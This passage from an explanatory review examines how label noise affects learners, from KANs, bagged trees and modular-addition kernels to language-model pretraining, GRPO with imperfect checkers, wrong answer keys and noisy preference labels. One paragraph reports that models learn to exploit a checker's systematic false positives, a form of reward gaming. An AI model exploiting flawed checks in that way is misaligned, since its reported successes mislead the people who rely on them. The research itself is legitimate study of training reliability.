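| MLP, trained with added noise | 95.6% | 87.0% |

The KAN's lead of nine percentage points disappeared once the MLP also had a penalty, in the form of weight decay. Sestak chose the strength of the weight decay so that both networks were about equally accurate on clean inputs. The result was the same without the most informative input and on data from a second sky survey.

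An experiment by Ni and colleagues is evidence against the idea that KANs are especially prone to fitting noise. They trained networks with up to 500,000 parameters on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with completely random labels. MLPs fitted 100% of the labels, while KANs built only from splines fitted 19.4%. With the correct labels, the MLPs reached 98.6% accuracy on new images and the KANs 97.3%, so the KANs learned the real pattern nearly as well. However, memorizing less does not necessarily mean predicting better when some labels are wrong, as Nikolaou's interpolating learners showed. Nobody tested these networks with a mixture of right and wrong labels.

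Extra flexibility can increase a model's error even when the model can still represent the true function. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) includes a test on a target that is a plain sum of curves. Adding one unnecessary unit, which multiplies curves together, typically made the error 5.6 times as large, with a range from 2.5 to 7.6 across sample sizes. The network could have set the extra unit to zero, but it had to learn to do so from noisy data.

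### Trees, formulas and prompts

Leo Breiman's 1996 paper on bagging used three artificial functions devised by the statistician Jerome Friedman. The first has ten inputs, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only five affect the output:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + ε

The test function combines an interaction between two inputs, a curved term and two linear terms. Five other inputs have no effect on the output. The added noise, ε, has variance 1. In each of 100 runs, Breiman drew 200 training examples and 1,000 test examples and compared a single regression tree with an average of 25 bagged trees. Bagging lowered the mean squared error from 11.4 to 6.2.

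Most of that improvement cannot come from averaging away label noise. The error fell by 5.2, but the noise variance is only 1, and a tree that copies a single label adds only about that much to the error. The function varies far more, with a variance of 23.8. Each repetition also drew new inputs, so the trees differed mainly because they were fitted to different parts of the function and split it in different places. Running the same test with ε = 0 would have separated the two causes.

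The noise added to Friedman's second function has a third of the signal's standard deviation, which makes its variance about 15,600. Bagging lowered the test error by 30%, from 30,800 to 21,700. The test labels were equally noisy, so subtracting the noise variance from both figures gives the errors against the noiseless function, which fell by 60%, from about 15,200 to 6,100.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead of fitting a flexible model. SRBench, a benchmark that La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, contains 130 problems for which the true formula is known. It adds Gaussian noise to the training labels at 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the root-mean-square size of the output, so a function with a large average value gets more noise even if it varies little. One score is the share of problems for which a method finds the true formula, apart from a constant offset or factor.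 AI Feynman, a method that looks for simplifying properties such as symmetry, did very well on physics formulas without noise but lost much of its advantage when noise was added. Noise had less effect on several methods that evolve formulas by mutation and selection. Finding the exact formula is harder than achieving a small error against the noise-free function, since a wrong formula can follow the true curve closely over the range of the data.

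Transformers, the networks behind language models, can also do regression on examples in their prompt without changing their weights. In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on prompts that each contained examples of a different random linear function with 20 inputs. The training prompts had no noise, but when the researchers added noise to the labels in test prompts, the transformer's error peaked near 20 examples. The error of ordinary least squares also peaks when the number of examples equals the number of parameters.

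Akyürek and colleagues, also in 2022, included noise in the training prompts. Their transformers' predictions were close to those of ridge regression with the best penalty for that noise level. This penalty is σ²/τ², where τ² is the variance of the true coefficients, so noisier prompts lead to stronger shrinkage. Together, the two experiments suggest that a transformer learns how to treat noise from the noise in its training prompts. A test of such a model should therefore vary the noise in the training prompts and the test prompts separately.

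### Modular addition with up to 32% wrong labels

In modular addition, the count wraps around as it does on a clock. With 61 positions, numbered 0 to 60, 40 + 30 gives 9 because the count returns to 0 after 60. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) used modular addition to find out which part of a model is damaged by label noise.

Half of the 3,721 possible pairs of numbers formed the training set, which gave about 30 examples of each answer, and the other half formed the test set. Each number was coded as 61 digits, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, so every number was equally far from every other. Pasternak made 2% to 32% of the training labels wrong, in steps of two percentage points. A model that has not found the rule can only guess, and would be right about 1.6% of the time.

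One learner was a neural network with two hidden layers. The other was a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a kernel method that also learns which features matter. It works in rounds:

1. Fit a kernel model to the training labels.
2. Measure how strongly the model's predictions respond to each input feature and to combinations of features.
3. Stretch the inputs along the directions with strong responses, shrink the others, and fit again.

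Both learners find the rule and reach perfect accuracy when the labels are correct, but their accuracies quickly diverge when some labels are wrong. The network stayed above 80% accuracy on the test pairs even when only 68% of its training labels were right. At that noise level, the RFM's accuracy was 68 percentage points lower.

Noise could have harmed the RFM in the features it learns or in the final kernel fit that turns those features into answers. To find out which, Pasternak trained an ordinary kernel model on the noisy labels, using the outputs of the network's first layer as inputs. With features from a network trained at 16% noise, the kernel model was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level. With features from a network trained at 32% noise, it was less accurate but still far better than the RFM.

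In a second swap, which used no network, Pasternak gave the kernel model random features with a circulant structure, in which each row of a table repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. This structure matches the wrap-around pattern of clock arithmetic. These features also greatly improved accuracy. The final kernel fit could therefore be accurate despite many wrong labels as long as its features suited the task, and the noise had instead damaged the RFM's feature learning.

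The near-perfect result at 32% noise needs careful interpretation, because the kernel model used features that a network had learned from labels with half as many errors. Someone with only the noisier labels could not obtain those features. The fair comparison uses features learned at 32% noise. Pasternak tracked these during training, and they also gave the kernel model higher accuracy than the complete network. With ReLU units, the difference reached 30 points at some stages.

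In the network, late damage appeared instead in the last step, which turns features into answers. As training continued at 32% noise, the network's test accuracy declined, but a kernel model on its first-layer features kept improving, and one on its second-layer features did not decline. So the network went on learning useful features while its last step fitted the wrong labels. The networks with the widest first layers did best, while widening the second layer did not help and may have increased overfitting. For a network like this, retraining only the last step with a more noise-tolerant method might recover accuracy that early stopping would otherwise have to protect.

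Pasternak's remedy for the RFM, the K-Inverse-RFM, closed 64% of the gap to the network on average and improved accuracy by up to 39 points. It performed about as well as the network up to about 14% noise. It mainly differs from the ordinary RFM by transforming the labels before the fit, so that each one becomes a combination of training examples. But it also averages the learned features over several rounds and uses a ridge penalty 1,000 times as strong, so the comparison does not show how much the transformed labels contributed. Running the ordinary RFM with the same penalty would show this.

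The main comparison also reports the highest test accuracy each model reached during training. In effect, this uses clean labels to choose the stopping point, which someone with only noisy data couldn't do. It favours any model that improves and then declines, as the network did here. A fairer comparison would hold back some of the noisy training pairs, stop where accuracy on those is highest, and report the clean accuracy at that point. Reporting both figures would show how much accuracy is lost by using noisy labels to choose the stopping point.

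### From simple targets to real data

A single simple target can refute a general claim. Long and Servedio used four data points to prove that a whole class of boosters can fail under random noise, however well they do on other data. Simple targets can also confirm a mechanism, when the measured errors follow a formula over a range of noise levels and sample sizes. They also allow swaps like Pasternak's, which depend on knowing what good features look like.

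These tests are much weaker evidence about which learner to use. The same four learners rank in nearly opposite orders on the sine wave and the step, and real targets may contain both smooth stretches and jumps. A model whose form happens to match the target, like the three-parameter wave, has an advantage that it would rarely have in practice. The number of inputs also matters, because a model with thousands of weak features can store noise in ways that a model with one input cannot. Above all, the experimenter chooses the noise, so a test with independent errors can't show whether the errors in a hospital's records are independent.

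A compromise is to build the target from real data. The experimenter fits a flexible model to the real examples, treats its predictions as the true function, adds noise of a realistic size, and runs the test on the real inputs. The inputs keep their correlations and gaps, and the experimenter can still calculate clean error. Learners of the same type as the fitted model tend to have an advantage, so experimenters should build two targets, for example one from boosted trees and one from a neural network, and check whether the learners rank in the same order on both.

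## Checking whether the lessons hold for language models

Language models also learn from labels, though the labels differ between stages of training. In pretraining, a model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text from the tokens before it. The label is the token that comes next in the text, so typing errors, garbled web pages and false statements become wrong labels.

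Developers then often train on human preferences. Labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A label is wrong here if the labeller picked the worse answer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead, by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the program on tests. The key may be wrong, or the checker may misjudge the answer.

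### Corrupted training text

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained a language model, image classifiers and image generators with the same shares of wrong labels. The language model was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and its wrong labels were tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. For the image models, the wrong labels were random incorrect classes. They lengthened training as the noise increased, so that each model was trained on the same amount of correct data.

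| Model and data | Score | No wrong labels | 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | Loss per token on clean text (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| Classifier, ImageNet | Accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| Generator, CIFAR-10 | Images that show the requested class | 94.1% | 40.6% |
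| Generator, CIFAR-100 | Images that show the requested class | 65.2% | 17.0% |

Peng and Jin conclude that language models are remarkably resilient and that image generators degrade catastrophically. Much of this contrast comes from the way they scored the models. If half the target tokens are random, an ideal model gives each real continuation half its true probability and spreads the other half of the total probability over the vocabulary. Halving a probability raises the loss by log 2, or 0.69. GPT-2's loss rose by 0.72, so it learned the patterns in the text almost as well as from clean data, but gave real continuations about half the probability. About half the tokens in text sampled from it would be random.

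The image generators were tested this way. Each one generated images of a requested class, and a separate classifier checked whether they matched it. A generator that copied the noisy data perfectly would produce the wrong class half the time, which would lower the CIFAR-10 score from 94% to about 47%. The actual score was 41%. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 33%, but the actual score was 17%, so that generator did lose much more than it would have by copying the noise perfectly.

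A classifier only has to pick the most probable class, and random errors don't change which class that is. With all 1.28 million ImageNet images, accuracy even rose by a percentage point, which Peng and Jin attribute to the extra training.

The language model's result also depended on averaging over more examples. With 50% random tokens, GPT-2 did not converge at the usual batch size (the number of examples averaged in each update), so Peng and Jin had to make the batches twelve times as large.

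Random tokens are an easy kind of noise for a model to handle. In a second test, Peng and Jin used the output of a partly trained model as the flawed targets, so the errors had a pattern. At a 50% error rate, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarizing news articles. They attribute the difference to the longer inputs in summarization, which narrow down the right output, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. Neither test covers a false claim that many web pages repeat. If the false version appears more often than the true one, a model will learn it as the more probable continuation, for the same reason that a classifier learns to overpredict diabetes from records that overreport it.

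### How checker errors change the learning signal

Most recent work on rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

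Let a be the false positive rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and b the false negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

which is also the factor by which flipped labels shrink a classifier's probabilities. Subtracting the mean leaves only differences between answers, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal again, but not its sign.

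*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.50.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. Let u be the probability that the model answers some question wrongly. Under GRPO, u changes at the rate

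−c · J · u²(1 − u)² / s

where c is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. Noise slows this down but does not change where it ends.
- If J is zero, the model drifts without improving.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

The slowdown is greatest late in training. As a model approaches perfect accuracy, a checker without false negatives gives nearly every answer the same reward, and dividing by the small standard deviation of the rewards keeps the updates large. False negatives keep the standard deviation from shrinking, so the updates shrink instead. Reducing u to a tenth of its value then takes about ten times the training done so far, instead of about three times.

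Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to write Python programs. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The runs were too short to confirm that noise leaves the end point unchanged. Two checkers with the same J are not equally good in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker.

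*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves, on the contrary, that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse final model. The disagreement probably comes from a penalty that many training runs include for moving away from the original model. An algorithm that maximizes the average reward minus λ times this penalty, without dividing by the standard deviation, can at best multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/λ). With λ = 0.25, a model that starts at 50% accuracy ends at 98% with a perfect checker but at 88% with J = 0.5, however long it trains.

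### Reversed rewards on whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the reward for every answer to a random share of the questions, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still climbed from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were right. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

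Another experiment by Lv and colleagues shows that most of the 67-point gain required no information about correctness. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and accuracy peaked at 70.2% before declining. Checking the answers therefore added less than six points to the peak, and the four points lost by reversing 40% of the rewards were about two thirds of that. The fraction is rough because it comes from single peaks on 500 problems.

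Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They too reversed all the rewards for a question at once, choosing at random whether to do so each time the question came up. When trained without noise, the model scored 0.890 on new problems late in training. With up to 20% noise, the score stayed within one point of that. It fell by 1.4 points at 25% noise, 2.0 points at 30%, and substantially more at 40% and above.

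Plesner and colleagues do not name a safe noise rate, because they had only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

They also tried other ways of flipping 10% of the results. The table gives the best score on new problems for Qwen3 8B and for GLM4 9B, a model from another family. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

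| What they flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a question | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every answer to a question | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for a single answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for a single answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the rewards of single answers did more harm than flipping all the rewards in a group, although Lv and colleagues had expected it to do less. GRPO's normalization may explain this. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every normalized reward and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one.

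Flipping one answer's reward can create a training signal where there should be none. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. If the checker accepts all eight, or wrongly rejects all eight, the rewards are equal and the model does not change. But if it rejects just one, that answer's normalized reward is −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each, so training pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. At a 10% flip rate, 57% of such groups contain at least one wrong rejection. These pushes cancel on average, but they add variance to every update.

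### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the idea that reinforcement learning tolerates bad data. They re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that a Qwen model could improve even when every answer key was wrong. The keys were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers that a checker had marked wrong. Using GPT-5 Pro and partly verifying its results by hand, Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the keys were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent way of writing the answer. This finding does not affect the experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed rewards on different data.

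Zhu and Kang removed the problems with correct keys and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Training with random whole numbers as keys lowered the model's accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points from its starting level.

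The damage grew steadily with the noise rate, from an average of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Zhu and Kang also tried five newer algorithms, including a forward correction that used the true noise rates, with 50% wrong keys. None consistently improved on GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

One experiment tested the effect of human errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Mistakes were found in 372 of 600 examples (62%) and corrected. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

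### How much the kind of error explains

The two sides' results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. The losses of 8 to 10 points come from training with no correct answer keys. With half the keys wrong, the newer algorithms lost more than three points on MATH-500, similar to the loss Lv and colleagues found with 40% of questions reversed.

The noise rate also means something different for reversed rewards than for wrong answer keys. Reversing a question's rewards rewards every wrong answer, but a wrong key rewards only the wrong answers that match it. Suppose a share η of keys is wrong, and a wrong answer to such a question matches the key with probability m. The false negative rate is then η and the false positive rate is ηm, so J = 1 − η(1 + m). With η = 0.5 and m = 0.3, J is 0.35 and training should still work, whereas reversing half the rewards makes J zero.

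Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of error. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while the wrong answer keys of Zhu and Kang followed the model's own mistakes. Training on such keys rewards the model for what it already tends to do, and its average reward was 149% higher than on correct keys. The wrong keys also stayed the same on every pass through the data, while Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time, so most of a question's rewards were right over many passes.

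*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction by adding errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives did the same, because the models learned to avoid the kinds of answer the checker wrongly rejected. Systematic false positives were more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them. Accuracy then stalled below its normal level or collapsed.

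As a model learns to exploit such errors, the false positive rate rises, so a value of J measured before training does not predict the outcome. In one comparison by Egashira and colleagues, the checker with the lower initial error rate produced the worse model. Using the exact checker at every tenth step was enough to turn a stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

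The damage depends on more than the kind of error, however. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, a systematic error. With up to 30% of keys replaced, most models did nearly as well as with clean keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. But at 50% and above, Meta's Llama models did clearly worse in mathematics, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

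Random errors, by contrast, sometimes do more harm than the theory allows. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Lv and colleagues, training of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were reversed. J was still 0.4, so the model should only have learned more slowly.

The model's prior knowledge seems to explain both results. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever share of the answer keys was wrong, which suggests that the model was memorizing them. Rahman and colleagues found that models tolerated noise better if their reasoning steps actually supported their final answers. Training a small Llama model on worked solutions, including the reasoning, let it improve despite noisy rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that Qwen2.5-7B withstands random rewards on mathematics, where it is already strong, but that neither Qwen nor Llama gains from them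 on difficult logic puzzles.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which purely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information (J = 0), so they should produce no systematic gain. The effect was small or negative in other model families, and it mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

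One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Almost any reward can look useful on such a test if it prompts the model to recall what it has memorized. Other researchers point to a side effect of the training algorithm or to the model's general strength, and the question remains open. For now, results for Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 are weak evidence about noise. Zhu and Kang's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it also includes AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which were released after the model.

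The results with completely wrong keys do not fit the formula for J either. At η = 1, J equals −m, so keys taken from the model's own mistakes should push accuracy below its starting point, but the model did about as well as with the format reward. When the keys were random numbers, which rarely match any answer, J was close to zero and accuracy should have barely changed, but it fell far below the starting point. A gain from learning the answer format could explain the first result but not the second.

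In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied answer keys that the model would never produce. Every answer to such a question earns zero, so the model learns nothing from the question, right or wrong. But the average score of a Qwen3 model on six mathematics tests still fell from 44.5% with 10% of these keys to 36.1% with 50%, probably because training steps were wasted when half the questions no longer produced any useful update.

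### Correcting noisy rewards

If a and b are known, subtracting a from every reward and dividing by J gives rewards that are right on average. In GRPO this changes nothing, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the first step and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the second, so the correction has to come after the normalization. Egashira and colleagues note that one method that does this amounts to changing the learning rate, which can make up for slow learning but cannot distinguish wrong keys from right ones.

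This fits the mixed results from correcting for noise. Gupta and Joshi report that correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Zhu and Kang tested forward correction on answer keys whose errors followed the model's own mistakes, and it failed even with the true noise rates. A single pair of rates describes the average question, but the errors differed from question to question.

Repairing the labels worked better. Yang and colleagues noticed that early in training, accuracy on questions with wrong keys rises almost as fast as on questions with right ones, and falls behind only later. After this early phase, their method checks the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer has stayed the same and is becoming more frequent, the method replaces the key with it. With 50% of keys impossible to match, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the level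 reached with only 10% noise. Across noise rates from 10% to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points with keys that were impossible to match and 3.9 points with wrong keys that the model does produce.

Using the model's own majority answer is risky on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

A different algorithm may also help against random flips. *VIMPO* (2026) introduces a method that learns to predict rewards and updates the model using the predictions instead of the raw rewards. With 25% of rewards flipped, both this method and the baseline got worse, but the new method stayed ahead on every test. Because the flips were random, this result does not contradict Zhu and Kang's finding about wrong keys.

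### Noisy preference labels

The usual loss for a reward model assumes that people prefer the first of two answers with probability

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. If labellers record the wrong preference at rate ε, the recorded probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), and the model learns the gap that matches this probability instead of the true one.

The earlier estimate of ε for InstructGPT's labellers, which assumed independent errors, was about 0.16. The table shows how such errors affect the scores, assuming unlimited data.

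| People who prefer the better answer | Labels that favour it | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 77% | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| 99% | 83% | 4.60 | 1.61 |

A reward model trained on noisy preference labels still gives the better answer the higher score, but the noise shrinks large gaps the most. An answer that almost everyone rejects scores only a little lower than one that most people reject, so reinforcement learning pushes the language model away from the worst answers less strongly. If there were one right preference for every pair, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of held-out labels.

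Both corrections for flipped class labels carry over. Forward correction uses −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)) as the loss, where Δ is now the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Backward correction simplifies to

−log σ(Δ) − (ε / (1 − 2ε)) · Δ

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a constant push towards a wider gap, with strength 0.24 at ε = 0.16. If many labellers compare similar answers, the pushes in opposite directions balance at the true gap. If a flexible model can fit each comparison separately, nothing opposes the push, so training needs a penalty on large scores or early stopping.

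Correction is also harmful when disagreement reflects real differences in taste. If people split 80 to 20 between two answers and nobody makes a mistake, correcting for ε = 0.16 would turn the split into 94 to 6. We cannot tell mistakes from differences in taste by the agreement rate alone. Asking the same people again later would help, because mistakes should change more often than tastes.

Averaging the weights of several reward models, as described earlier, reduces the number of swapped preferences they reproduce. Lv and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it. They used about 38,500 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and took reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% from different points in training. GPT-4o compared the resulting language models on 200 prompts. The language model trained with the 85% accurate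 reward model had a net advantage of only 4% of comparisons over the one trained at 75% accuracy, but a large advantage over the one trained at 65%.

If these errors were random and equally common in both directions, J would be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Lv and colleagues had found only a small loss in mathematics at J = 0.2, so the reward model's errors appear to have been more harmful than random flips. That would be expected if the errors followed a pattern, but the tasks and scoring differed too. The experiment also doesn't directly test the effect of flipped preferences, because the weaker reward models were trained on the same labels for less time.

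*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates a reward model's error rates on a small set of checked answers and uses them to correct the updates. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. Reward models can make one kind of error much more often than the other. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so J was 0.59.

The correction assumes that error rates are the same for all answers of equal correctness, but preference errors often depend on other features of what people compare. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study of reinforcement learning from preferences with such errors. In some settings, the errors significantly degraded the performance of a leading method designed for noisy labels, and a method with no protection against noise often did better.
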